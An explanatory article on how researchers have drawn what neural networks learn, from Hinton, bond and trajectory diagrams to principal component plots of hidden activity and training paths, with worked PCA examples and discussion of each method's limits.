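# Visualizing what neural networks learn, from early weight diagrams and radial basis function networks to principal component plots of training

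## What can be drawn in a neural network, and how principal component analysis flattens it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into outputs, such as a label. Training sets those numbers from examples. A list of several million numbers explains very little, so since the late 1980s researchers have drawn pictures of networks to see what they learn and how. These pictures can be hard to tell apart because a dot on a pair of axes may represent a single photograph in one figure and an entire network in another. Many of them also depend on principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that can replace millions of coordinates with two.

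### A network with nine weights

The basic component of a network is the unit, also called a neuron or node. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum (de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025, *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*). A common activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. A network of such units is called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the hidden units instead respond to the distance between the input and a stored centre.

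A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit has nine adjustable numbers, because each of the three units has two weights and a bias. (Biases count as weights from here on.) In this example, the hidden and output units all apply a sigmoid. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, the second has weights −1 and 2 and bias 0, and the output unit has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. For the input (1, 0), the first hidden unit computes 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.731. The second computes −1, which becomes 0.269. The output unit receives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 and returns 0.614.

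Suppose the correct answer for this input is 1. The loss measures how wrong the network is, and a simple choice is the squared gap, here (1 − 0.614)² = 0.149. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The nine slopes together are the gradient. The algorithm then subtracts from each weight its slope times a chosen constant, the learning rate. The weight from the first hidden unit to the output has slope −0.134, so a learning rate of 0.5 raises it from 1 to 1.067. That change alone raises the output to 0.625 and lowers the loss to 0.141. A real step changes all nine weights at once and usually averages the loss over a random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy.

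Training repeats this thousands of times or more, usually from random starting weights. Rumelhart et al. (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, described the standard way to compute the slopes, which works backwards from the error at the output. They also reported that the hidden units came to represent important features of the task, although nobody had specified them. Much of the later drawing was done to make these features visible.

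### What one plotted point stands for

In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed what people draw of a neural network, including its wiring, its weights, the activity of its units and its loss over time. The most literal picture is a diagram with a circle for each unit and a line for each weight, where colour or thickness shows the weight's sign and size. Such a diagram is readable with nine weights, but in large networks the lines cross so often that Hohman and colleagues compare the result to a hairball.

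The alternative is to treat all the weights as the coordinates of one point. In this weight space the example network is the point (2, −1, −1, −1, 2, 0, 1, −1, 0), and changing any weight moves it. Different points usually give different functions, but there are exceptions that matter for pictures. Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018), in *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering*, write that each assignment of values to the parameters gives a different function. However, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann, in *Visualizing statistical models*, point out that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the model unchanged. In the example the swap moves the network a distance of about 6.8 in weight space and changes none of its outputs.

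Hidden space has one axis for each hidden unit, and each input is a point in it. The input (1, 0) is at (0.731, 0.269), the input (0, 0) at (0.269, 0.5) and the input (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.731). A plot of many inputs in hidden space shows which ones the hidden layer places close together. The axes have no predefined names. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* with a cartoon network whose hidden units have labels such as "Paw" and "Fur", then warn that real networks find patterns which people only afterwards recognise as features.

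When a network has only two inputs, one can show its output by plotting every possible input as a point on a plane and colouring it by the network's answer. Wickham and colleagues did this for a network with four hidden units that separated two classes of points. They then drew, for each hidden unit, the line where its activity crosses one half. The straight pieces of the bent boundary between the classes came from these four lines.

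The other picture shows the whole network as a point in function space, whose coordinates are the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The example network's coordinates are 0.44, 0.32, 0.61 and 0.44, its outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the hidden units does not move the point. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have different positions in hidden space but produce the same output, so a picture of the outputs cannot replace one of the hidden layer either.

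The loss surface adds a dimension to weight space, where the height above each point is the loss of the network with those weights. Nearly all of these networks have never been trained. With two weights, the surface would be a landscape of hills and valleys, but with nine it needs ten dimensions. Where a training run ends on the surface can depend on where it began. Wickham and colleagues trained 600 small networks on their two-class problem, from 200 random starts for each of three sizes. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. Most runs stopped at 92%, no better than separating the classes with a straight line, and only one network classified every point correctly.

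The trajectory is the path a network takes through training. To trace it, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and join them in order. Each point represents the whole network at one moment. The path can run through weight space, or through function space if researchers record outputs instead of weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) still treats training as a trajectory and looks for compact descriptions of it. It cites PCA of saved weights among earlier methods.

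### Linear projection

One way to draw a point with nine coordinates on paper is to choose two perpendicular directions of length 1, u and v, and plot the point's dot products with u and v. (A dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.) This is a linear projection, and it works like a shadow. If u and v are the first two axes, the points (3, 4, 0, …) and (3, 4, 100, …) land on the same dot.

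The same holds for any choice of directions. Adding a vector perpendicular to both u and v to a point changes neither plotted number. A point in nine dimensions can move in seven independent directions without shifting its dot, and a point in 25 million dimensions can move in 25 million minus two. Projection can shorten distances but can't lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart as their dots, and they may be any distance apart even if the dots touch. A trajectory can therefore cross itself in the plot without having returned to an earlier point in the original space.

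In an example from chemistry, Wickham and colleagues measured how three varieties of wine differ on several variables and drew a region of uncertainty around each variety's average. The regions were clearly far apart in most projections but looked close together in a few. Someone who saw only one of those few would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the choice of directions matters.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

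PCA takes the directions from the data. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, imagines three cameras filming a ball on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every instant yields six numbers, yet the ball only moves back and forth along one line. PCA recovers that line as the direction in which the six numbers vary most. For a network the "instants" are checkpoints and the numbers are weights:

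1. Stack the checkpoints as the rows of a matrix, with n rows for n checkpoints and p columns for p weights.
2. Subtract from each column its mean. The average checkpoint is now at the origin. Call the centred matrix X.
3. Form the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n − 1), a p × p table of how each pair of weights varies together, and find its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of S is a direction a for which Sa = λa, so that S stretches it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue, without turning it.
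4. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first, and call them PC1, PC2 and so on. Project each centred row onto PC1 and PC2 to get its two plotted coordinates, or scores.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all. The result is the explained variance of that component.

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) derives the reason for using eigenvectors. The variance of the data along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀSa. Maximizing this while holding the length at 1 gives Sa = λa, so a is an eigenvector of S and the variance along it is λ. PC1 is the direction with the largest λ, and each later component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the original columns because PCA only changes the axes, which preserves that total, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*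 (2026) explains. Each component can therefore be described as having a "share" of the total variance.

Jolliffe and Cadima also show that the plane of PC1 and PC2 is the best flat approximation to the data, in that it minimizes the sum of squared distances between the points and their projections. In their example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, PC1 explains 78.8% of the variance and represents overall size, while PC2 explains 16.7% and reflects shape. Training plots also report the variance each component explains. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports 91.8% for PC1 and 4.7% for PC2 in one network that solves a physics problem, and 90.0% and 6.2% in another.

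The sign of each principal component is arbitrary, so two programs may draw the same path as mirror images. The result also depends on units. In weight space, a layer whose weights move a lot counts for more than one whose weights move little, whatever their effect on the output. PCA also uses only straight axes. In his tutorial, Shlens gives the example of a passenger on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on one angle but whose circular path needs two components. He also calls it a "strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption" that the high-variance directions are the important ones.

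### Why a small matrix is enough

For a large network, the covariance matrix in step 3 can be too large to work with. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, has about 25 million weights, so its covariance matrix would have about 625 trillion entries. With 100 checkpoints, we can instead use XXᵀ, a 100 × 100 matrix in which each entry is the dot product of two centred checkpoints.

The two matrices XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose u is an eigenvector of the small one, so that XXᵀu = λu with λ not zero. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ:

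XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu).

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same λ. It cannot be the zero vector, because its squared length is uᵀXXᵀu, which equals λ when u has length 1. The same argument also works in reverse. Dividing by n − 1 to get the covariance rescales every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the percentages don't change. The scores, which are the coordinates of the checkpoints along a component, take little extra computation because they are the entries of u times √λ. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) use this small matrix to work out what PCA does to a path of pure noise.

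Centring also makes the rows of X sum to zero, so at most n − 1 eigenvalues are nonzero. A hundred checkpoints therefore always fit exactly into 99 dimensions, however many weights the network has.

### Three checkpoints by hand

Let e1 and e2 be perpendicular vectors of length 1 in a weight space of any size. A network starts at 0 and takes two steps of equal length at a right angle, first to e1 and then to e1 + e2. All other coordinates stay at zero, so two numbers are enough to describe each checkpoint. The mean of the three checkpoints is (2/3, 1/3).

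| Checkpoint | Position | After centring | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−2/3, −1/3) | −0.707 | −0.236 |
| e1 | (1, 0) | (1/3, −1/3) | 0 | 0.471 |
| e1 + e2 | (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.707 | −0.236 |

The sum of squares in each centred column is 2/3, and the products of the two columns add up to 1/3, so XᵀX has 2/3 on its diagonal and 1/3 off it. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 1), so the eigenvalue is 1. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives a third of (1, −1), so the eigenvalue is 1/3. The eigenvalues add up to 4/3, so PC1 explains 1 ÷ (4/3) = 75% of the variance and PC2 explains 25%. Scaling the two eigenvectors to length 1 and projecting the centred data onto them gives the scores in the table. In the plot, the path rises to the middle checkpoint and then falls.

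The small matrix, which holds the dot products of the centred checkpoints, is 3 × 3 with rows (5, −1, −4), (−1, 2, −1) and (−4, −1, 5), all divided by 9. Its eigenvectors are (−1, 0, 1) with eigenvalue 1, (−1, 2, −1) with eigenvalue 1/3, and (1, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 0. The first two match the PC1 and PC2 columns of the table, up to scale.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) subtracts the final weights, rather than the mean, from each earlier checkpoint, which puts the end of training at the origin. If the software does not then centre the data itself, the eigenvalues for the three checkpoints here become 2.618 and 0.382, and the shares become 87% and 13%, although the path is the same.

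## The first pictures of weights and hidden units, 1986–1992

In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, reported that hidden units had come to represent features nobody had specified. The only record of those features was a list of weights. Hinton also introduced one of the earliest ways to draw such a list. *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, by Shultz and Elman, traces the method to work he published with Terrence Sejnowski the same year.

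### A box for each weight

A Hinton diagram has one box for each weight. The area of the box is proportional to the weight's magnitude, and the box is white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative. *Preliminary Research*, a review of network displays from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, describes a common layout in which each hidden or output unit has its own panel. The bottom row of the panel shows the weights from the inputs, the middle row those to or from hidden units, and the top row those to the output.

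The example network with nine weights would need three panels. Leaving the biases aside, the first hidden unit's panel would have a white box for its input weight of 2, a black box with half that area for its input weight of −1, and a white box in the top row for its weight of 1 to the output. This output weight would also appear in the output unit's panel, because it connects the two units. A reader has to match boxes across panels to see how the units work together.

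In *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), Wejchert and Tesauro objected that the position of a box in these diagrams may have little to do with the layout of the network, and that the boxes make changing weights hard to follow. The WPI review adds that people judge areas less accurately than lengths. The boxes show weight by area, so a weight four times as large as another has a box only twice as wide.

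### Bond diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro, of IBM's Watson research centre, designed a new picture to meet each objection. The bond diagram keeps the layout of the network. Each unit is a disc whose area is proportional to its threshold, which serves as the bias. Triangles extend from each disc towards the units it connects to, and their length shows the size of the weight. Red triangles are positive and blue ones negative. The length can also show how fast training is changing each weight.

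Wejchert and Tesauro tried the diagram on networks that were learning Boolean functions, where every input is 0 or 1. The simplest was the majority function, which needs no hidden units and outputs 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. The weights grew from small random values to nearly equal positive ones, and the disc of the output unit became large. The diagram shows that the unit counts the inputs that are on, and that a large threshold keeps the output off unless the count is high enough.

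Their harder example was symmetry. A network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output had to recognise inputs that read the same in both directions, such as 101101. It had 17 weights, counting biases. The bond diagram showed that the weights into each hidden unit formed mirror pairs, with a different strength for each pair. In the network they drew, the outermost pair of inputs had the strongest weights, and the other pairs had progressively weaker ones. Which pair had the strongest weights depended on the random starting weights.

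A hidden unit with the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4 shows why such a hierarchy works. If the input is symmetric, every pair of opposite weights cancels and the sum is 0. If it isn't, at least one pair doesn't cancel and leaves ±4, ±2 or ±1. These leftovers can't cancel each other, because each is larger in magnitude than all the smaller ones combined. If every pair used the weights 1 and −1, the input 100010 would also give 0, although it is not symmetric.

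By watching the animation, Wejchert and Tesauro found that the early part of training mattered most. The signs of the weights into the hidden units settled during this period, and later training mainly adjusted their relative sizes. They plotted the total error in another window, but it typically stayed high during this early stage, so the error curve revealed little about it.

### Trajectory diagrams

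Their second picture follows the weights through training. For a unit with n incoming weights, draw n spokes from a centre, one for each weight. Draw each weight as an arrow along its spoke, pointing backwards if the weight is negative, and add the arrows. The sum is the point to plot. If spoke k makes an angle θₖ with the horizontal, the coordinates are

x = Σ wₖ cos θₖ and y = Σ wₖ sin θₖ.

Repeating this during training gives a path, and the colour of each point shows the network's error at that moment, which gives a rough impression of the loss surface along the path. Wejchert and Tesauro drew one such diagram for each hidden unit of the symmetry network, so each path represented a route through a space of six weights.

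Apart from its scale, the trajectory diagram is a linear projection. With n evenly spaced spokes, where n is at least three, the cosines and sines of the spoke angles form two perpendicular vectors of length √(n/2), so six spokes magnify the projection by about 1.73. The diagram differs from PCA mainly because its spokes are fixed before training begins, whereas PCA computes its plane from the path itself.

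In runs that succeeded, the two hidden units followed either matching or opposite paths. Both arrangements can solve the problem. An asymmetric input may give a positive or a negative sum, and a single sigmoid unit can't separate both from 0. Two units with opposite weights can, since one responds to large positive sums and the other to large negative ones. Two units with the same weights also work if their thresholds differ. A sum of 0 then turns on only the unit with the lower threshold, while a large positive sum turns on both and a large negative sum turns on neither.

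In runs that failed, one hidden unit usually followed a normal path and the other left it early in training. The second unit had the wrong signs on its weights, and gradient descent did not correct them. Based on the diagrams, Wejchert and Tesauro suggested that learning might improve if the units started in the right directions. They did not report testing this or say how many runs failed.

### What the spokes lose

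Wejchert and Tesauro acknowledged that, with more than two weights, different settings share the same dot. A short calculation that is not in their paper shows how different those settings can be. If the spokes are evenly spaced, adding the same amount c to every weight moves the dot by c times the sum of the spoke directions. That sum is zero, because turning the spokes by one position leaves it unchanged, and only the zero vector is unchanged by such a turn. The dot therefore does not move, however large c is.

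If the weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4 lie on spokes at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°, their vector sum puts the dot at (4.5, 7.79). Adding 4 to each weight gives 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 and leaves the dot in the same place, though the two units are 9.8 apart in weight space. The first unit computes 0 for every symmetric input and for no asymmetric one. The second computes 8 for both 100001, which is symmetric, and 100000, which isn't.

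The majority function would be an especially bad case for a trajectory diagram. Its solution has nearly equal weights, and equal weights always put the dot at the centre. Training also begins near the centre, because the starting weights are small. The trajectory of the network's six input weights would end about where it began, and only the colour would show that the network had learned.

Dots in different places still mean different weights, so the early departures in the failed runs were real. Matching paths alone would not prove that two units had the same weights, but the bond diagram could show whether they did, since it displays every weight separately.

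In *Survey of Implementation and Visualization of Neural Networks*, Gauntt describes another version of the trajectory diagram. It uses two of a unit's weights as the axes and varies the line's thickness with the error. These axes are easy to read, but the plot leaves out any other weights.

### Lines and shades on the input plane

Craven and Shavlik's *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1992) surveyed these methods. Tzeng and Ma's *Opening the Black Box* (2005) lists the surveyed methods as Hinton diagrams, bond diagrams, trajectory diagrams, hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots. The last two show what weights do to inputs, so a reader doesn't have to work this out from the sizes of the weights.

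A hyperplane diagram has the network's two inputs as its axes and a line for each unit in the first hidden layer, drawn where the unit's activity crosses one half, like the lines that Wickham and colleagues drew. In the example network, the lines are 2x − y − 1 = 0 and −x + 2y = 0. Redrawing the lines during training shows them moving into place between the classes. Pratt and Nicodemus (1994), in *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, recommended this kind of animation for developing hypotheses about how networks learn.

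The line does not show how sharply a unit switches. If we multiply a unit's weights and bias by 10, its line stays in the same place, but its activity changes from low to high over a tenth of the distance. A response-function plot shows this difference by shading every point of the input plane by the unit's activity. Gauntt credits the method to Lang in the late 1980s. The plot also works for units in later layers, where the boundary may be curved.

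| Picture | What it shows | Where it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton diagram | The size and sign of every weight | Large networks, which have too many boxes to compare |
| Bond diagram | The same weights in the network's layout | Large networks, where the triangles crowd each other |
| Trajectory diagram | The path of one unit's incoming weights | Three or more weights, when different settings can share a dot |
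| Hyperplane diagram | Where each unit of the first hidden layer switches | More than two inputs, or three with a drawing in perspective |
| Response-function plot | A unit's activity for every possible input | More than two inputs |

One response-function plot can show the complete output of a network with two inputs, even if it has a thousand hidden units. The symmetry network is tiny, but it has six inputs, so one plot isn't enough. One could vary two inputs and hold the other four at 0 or 1, but there are 15 ways to choose the two and 16 ways to set the rest, so each unit would need 240 plots. Gauntt suggests using PCA to view longer inputs in two dimensions. This helps more with the data points than with the boundary, because a boundary in many dimensions usually projects onto the entire plane. A two-dimensional slice would still show the boundary as a line, but only for the inputs in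 that slice.

Bond diagrams have problems even in small networks. Gauntt reports Craven and Shavlik's objection that biases are hard to compare with weights when one is drawn as an area and the other as a length. The diagrams also don't show the units' activity for any particular input, a gap noted in the WPI review. The IBM workstation that Wejchert and Tesauro used was too slow to display more than about 30 weights in real time, though a more powerful graphics machine could handle larger networks. They hoped to extend their methods to tens of thousands of weights. In 2005, Tzeng and Ma still considered Hinton and bond diagrams impractical for large networks.

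Tzeng and Ma also note that a large weight into a hidden unit may have little effect if the weight out of that unit is small, so the most prominent box or triangle in a diagram does not necessarily represent the most important weight.

Craven and Shavlik also tried to make the network itself easier to read by building it from a set of roughly correct rules, which determined its connections and starting weights. Pictures of these networks were easier to interpret because the units corresponded to parts of rules from the beginning. The approach requires someone to know approximate rules already, so it doesn't work for a network meant to discover them.

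### Elman's paths through a sentence

Shultz and Elman complain that networks learning the same problem end up with different patterns of weights, and that the most noticeable feature of weight diagrams is often their complexity. Researchers could also study the activity of the hidden units. They could run many inputs through a trained network, record the activity each time, and look for inputs that produced similar patterns.

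At first, researchers mostly used cluster analysis, which groups inputs by how close their hidden-unit activations are and draws the groups as a tree. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to see how a network moved from one state to the next as it processed a sentence. A tree shows little of that movement, so he turned to principal component analysis (PCA), first in a 1989 technical report.

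In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) developed the simple recurrent network from a proposal by Michael Jordan. Its memory is a set of context units that store a copy of the hidden activity after each word. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive both the word and the copy, so their activity can depend on everything the network has read so far.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained such a network, with 70 hidden units in its main layer, to predict the next word of sentences from a small artificial grammar. The vocabulary had 23 items, including the full stop. Each word was a list of zeros with a single 1, so the input did not mark it as a noun or a verb, singular or plural. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and some required an object while others forbade one. Nouns could have relative clauses,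 which could contain further relative clauses. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the network has to predict a plural verb after "chases", even though the nearest noun and verb are both singular.

Training had four stages, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first stage had no relative clauses, and 75% of the sentences in the last stage were complex. In pilot runs that used the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, the network failed to learn the task. Several words can usually come next, so Elman compared the outputs on new sentences with the probability of each possible next word. The error was 0.177, compared with at least 1.92 for a network that activated every output equally.

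For the PCA, Elman froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network and saved the 70 hidden activities after each word. Each row of the data matrix was a word in its context, and each column was a hidden unit. Plotting activity this way has the advantage that swapping two hidden units only reorders the columns and leaves the scores the same, up to sign. Researchers began applying PCA to training itself in 1997, with checkpoints as the rows and weights as the columns.

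Elman then examined the paths of selected sentences along different components. He called these paths trajectories too, though they show one trained network reading a sentence with its weights fixed.

The second principal component varied with whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths differed at the first noun and came together after the verb, when this information was no longer useful. Elman then tried "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had been in the training data. The paths stayed apart through the relative clause and met at the main verb.

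The plane of PC1 and PC3 separated verbs that can't take an object ("walks"), verbs that may take one ("sees") and verbs that must take one ("chases"). A noun's position depended on whether it was a subject or an object. PC4 separated nouns from verbs in general.

Elman plotted PC1 and PC11 to show how the network represented relative clauses. "Boy chases boy" traced a simple path from subject to verb to object. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause traced a similar path, shifted to the left and slightly down. A second clause nested inside the first shifted the path again, so its position showed how deeply the clause was embedded. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels, which most affected sentences where correct agreement depended on the depth.

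Ten components have more variance than PC11, so a plot of just PC1 and PC2 would have missed the pattern. Later experiments tested directly whether a network depends most on its high-variance directions. But seventy components form 2,415 pairs, and someone who looks through enough of them may find an appealing pattern by chance. Elman's best defence is that the pattern for relative clauses held for all sentences with the same grammatical form, and that several of the sentences were new to the network.

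It is harder to tell whether the network used the information shown in the plots. Elman noted that PCA is linear, while later layers may combine the components in nonlinear ways, so the plots may give an incomplete picture of the computation. He also found that the paths for two relative clauses at the end of a sentence were in different places, although the network could have predicted every word equally well without telling the clauses apart. A visible difference in hidden space therefore shows that information is present, but the output may not depend on it.

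### Sanger's contributions

Plain PCA has no access to the connections that leave the hidden layer. A unit whose activity varies widely can dominate PC1 even if its outgoing weight is almost zero. In 1989 Sanger proposed including that weight. As Shultz and Elman describe the method, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit is

contribution = outgoing weight × activity × sign of the target.

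The sign is +1 if the correct output is high and −1 if it is low, so a positive contribution always pushes the output towards the right answer. In the example network, the input (1, 0) gives hidden activities of 0.731 and 0.269, and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1. If the target is 1, the first unit contributes 0.731, which pushes the output towards the target, and the second contributes −0.269, which pushes it away.

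Suppose unit A has an activity with standard deviation 0.4 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, unit B has an activity with standard deviation 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 5, and the two activities are uncorrelated. The variances are 0.16 and 0.01, so in plain PCA the first component is unit A, with 94% of the variance. Multiplying the activities by the outgoing weights (and leaving out the sign of the target) changes the standard deviations to 0.04 and 0.5. The first component is now unit B, which affects the output more, with over 99% of the variance.

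Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. The contributions formed a three-dimensional array, with one number for each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input. Sanger took two-dimensional slices of the array and ran PCA on each. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden units together produce that output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to.

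Standardizing contributions before PCA can defeat the purpose of using them. Many analysts divide each column by its standard deviation to make columns in different units comparable. But a column of contributions is a column of activities multiplied by a constant weight, so its standard deviation scales with the size of that weight. The division cancels the weight's size and leaves only its sign. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane made this criticism of their own earlier work, which had used standardized contributions, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*.

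They repeated the analysis without standardizing or using the sign of the target, since a network has no access to the target while it computes an output. One test was the two-spirals problem, in which a network must decide which of two interlocking spirals a point belongs to. None of the earlier analyses had separated the spirals, but in one network PC2 and PC4 together now separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral. Those two components explained 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance. PC1 explained 40.7%, but it mainly followed the horizontal position of the input and did not distinguish the spirals, even though the analysis included the outgoing weights.

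### A network with 300 hidden units

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, John Bullinaria later tested these methods on a much larger network, a relative of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. The network had more than 100,000 weights between the inputs and the hidden layer alone, and it learned to pronounce all 2,998 one-syllable English words in its training set correctly.

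The first three principal components of the hidden activity explained 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, about a quarter in total. When Bullinaria averaged the activity for each letter-sound pair, a plot of the first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters. In a plot of individual words, exceptions such as "give" appeared in the wrong group, although the network pronounced them correctly. Cutting the hidden layer to 30 units raised the three shares only to 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%.

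Bullinaria had more success with directions taken from the network's outgoing weights. For each sound, he multiplied the hidden activities by the weights to that output unit, added the products and subtracted the threshold. The result is the sum of the unsigned form of Sanger's contributions, and it equals the input to the output unit's sigmoid. Plotting the sum for the short "i" against the sum for the long "i" separated the two groups, with words such as "pint" and "hive" near the border. But each plot compares only two of the 38 sounds, so the reader has to know which two to compare.

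Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates groups chosen in advance. With 160 examples, it separated the short and long "i" perfectly. It did equally well when he assigned the same examples to two groups at random, because 300 hidden units are enough to separate 160 points however they are labeled. With all 511 examples from the training data, differences between the groups accounted for 98% of the variance for the real sounds and still 61% for the random groups.

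## Principal component plots of training in small networks, 1997–2004

Elman had applied PCA to hidden activity. In 1997 Marcus Gallagher and Tom Downs, of the University of Queensland, published two papers that applied it to a network's checkpoints instead. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) cites both papers among earlier attempts to show how weights evolve.

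A principal component plot would suit the majority network from 1989, whose learning barely shows in a trajectory diagram. Its six input weights grow together, so PC1 would be the direction in which all six increase equally, and the path would appear as a long line.

*Visualization of learning in multilayer perceptron networks using principal component analysis* (Gallagher and Downs, 2003) reported that such plots worked for many learning algorithms, including backpropagation, and gave some insight into the error surface. Bosman (2019), in a thesis on the loss surfaces of neural networks, wrote that Gallagher's work with PCA and similar techniques revealed many flat areas with sudden cliffs or ravines. The method did not become widely known. *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA* (Lorch, 2016) proposed it for deep networks without citing Gallagher and Downs.

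### Which weights mattered

Each principal component has one entry per weight, and the squares of the entries add up to 1. In the majority network, each of the six entries of PC1 would be 0.41, whose square is about one sixth. If one entry were 0.9 instead, that weight would account for 81% of the squared distance the network covers along PC1. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-layer Perceptron Error Surfaces*, Gallagher (2000) found that PCA could indicate how significant individual weights were to training.

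A large entry means that a weight moved a long way, which may have little to do with its effect. For example, recording an input length in metres instead of millimetres makes its values 1,000 times smaller, so its weight must be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect on the unit. Two networks could therefore give the same answers about the same objects but have very different first components.

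Another problem is that weights can grow late in training with little effect on the output. If a hidden unit with activity 1 feeds a sigmoid output unit, raising the weight between them from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0.5 to 0.731. Raising it from 5 to 10 only lifts the output from 0.9933 to 0.99995, although the weight moves five times as far. In *On Some Factors Influencing MLP Error Surface* (2004), Kordos and Duch observed that output weights tend to outgrow hidden weights near the end of training. They stopped training before convergence, which kept the layers' contributions comparable. If they had continued, output weights might have dominated the components.

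A small entry can also mislead, because a weight that starts at a useful value and stays there has an entry near 0, even if the network would fail without it. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation before the PCA removes differences in scale, but then a weight that moved from 0 to 0.001 counts as much as one that moved from 0 to 10. A more direct check is to return a weight to its starting value and measure how much the loss rises.

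### The loss above the plane

Mirosław Kordos and Włodzisław Duch computed PC1 and PC2 from the training path and made a three-dimensional plot showing the loss as height above the PC1–PC2 plane. Their loss was the squared error, scaled so that it could not exceed 1.

Kordos and Duch tried this on more than 20 datasets, mostly from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. One network, with four hidden units and 35 weights including biases, sorted iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Some runs estimated the gradient numerically, others searched for better weights without a gradient, and others used standard backpropagation. The first two kinds nearly converged in only about 15 epochs (passes through the training data). They saved the weights after each epoch and ran PCA on them.

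The first two principal components (PC1 and PC2) typically accounted for about 95% of the variance. The first eigenvalue was usually about ten times the second, so PC1 must have accounted for roughly 86% and PC2 for roughly 9%. Kordos and Duch therefore stretched the PC2 axis in their plots, which makes the surface easier to read but makes narrow ravines look wider than they are.

In networks with a hidden layer, the surface looked like a starfish, with ridges and ravines running outward from a middle region where the loss was moderately high. The best solutions lay along the ravines, and rarely in craters. These ravines kept descending as the weights grew, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1. If the target is 1 and the output is σ(w), the squared error is about 0.00004 at w = 5 and 0.000000002 at w = 10, and it reaches 0 only at infinity. The ravines can stop descending sooner if the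 loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Bosman reports that in Kordos and Duch's longer study, *A Survey of Factors Influencing MLP Error Surface* (2004), weight decay gave the surface a parabolic shape.

The surface also changed with the network and the data. Networks without a hidden layer had surfaces made up of two or four nearly flat areas joined by slopes. Those with too few hidden units had surfaces with high plateaus and no ravines leading down to good solutions, and the iris network's surface developed large flat areas when it had 100 hidden units. Surfaces were more intricate for problems in which a straight line can't separate the classes.

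The error surface for an appendicitis dataset with 21 examples of one class and 85 of the other was lopsided. It became quite symmetric when Kordos and Duch kept only 21 examples of each class. This is probably because plateaus where the network's output doesn't depend on its input can have very different heights in the full dataset. A network that always predicts the larger class is wrong 20% of the time on that dataset, while one that always predicts the smaller class is wrong 80% of the time. On the balanced data, both are wrong half the time.

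### What 95% of the variance leaves out

Kordos and Duch argued that the plots reflect the error surface very well because the two components hold so much of the variance. But this is the variance of the weights along a path, and the percentage would be the same for any loss values along that path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later showed that even a random walk in many dimensions has about three quarters of its variance in its first two principal components, so a high percentage is less impressive than it seems.

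The remaining 5% can matter a lot in a narrow ravine. A sideways move of 0.1 may change the loss as much as a move of 10 along the floor, but its squared length is 10,000 times smaller. If the path wobbles slightly between the walls, PCA may leave that direction out of the plane. The plot would then show the gentle slope of the floor without the steep walls.

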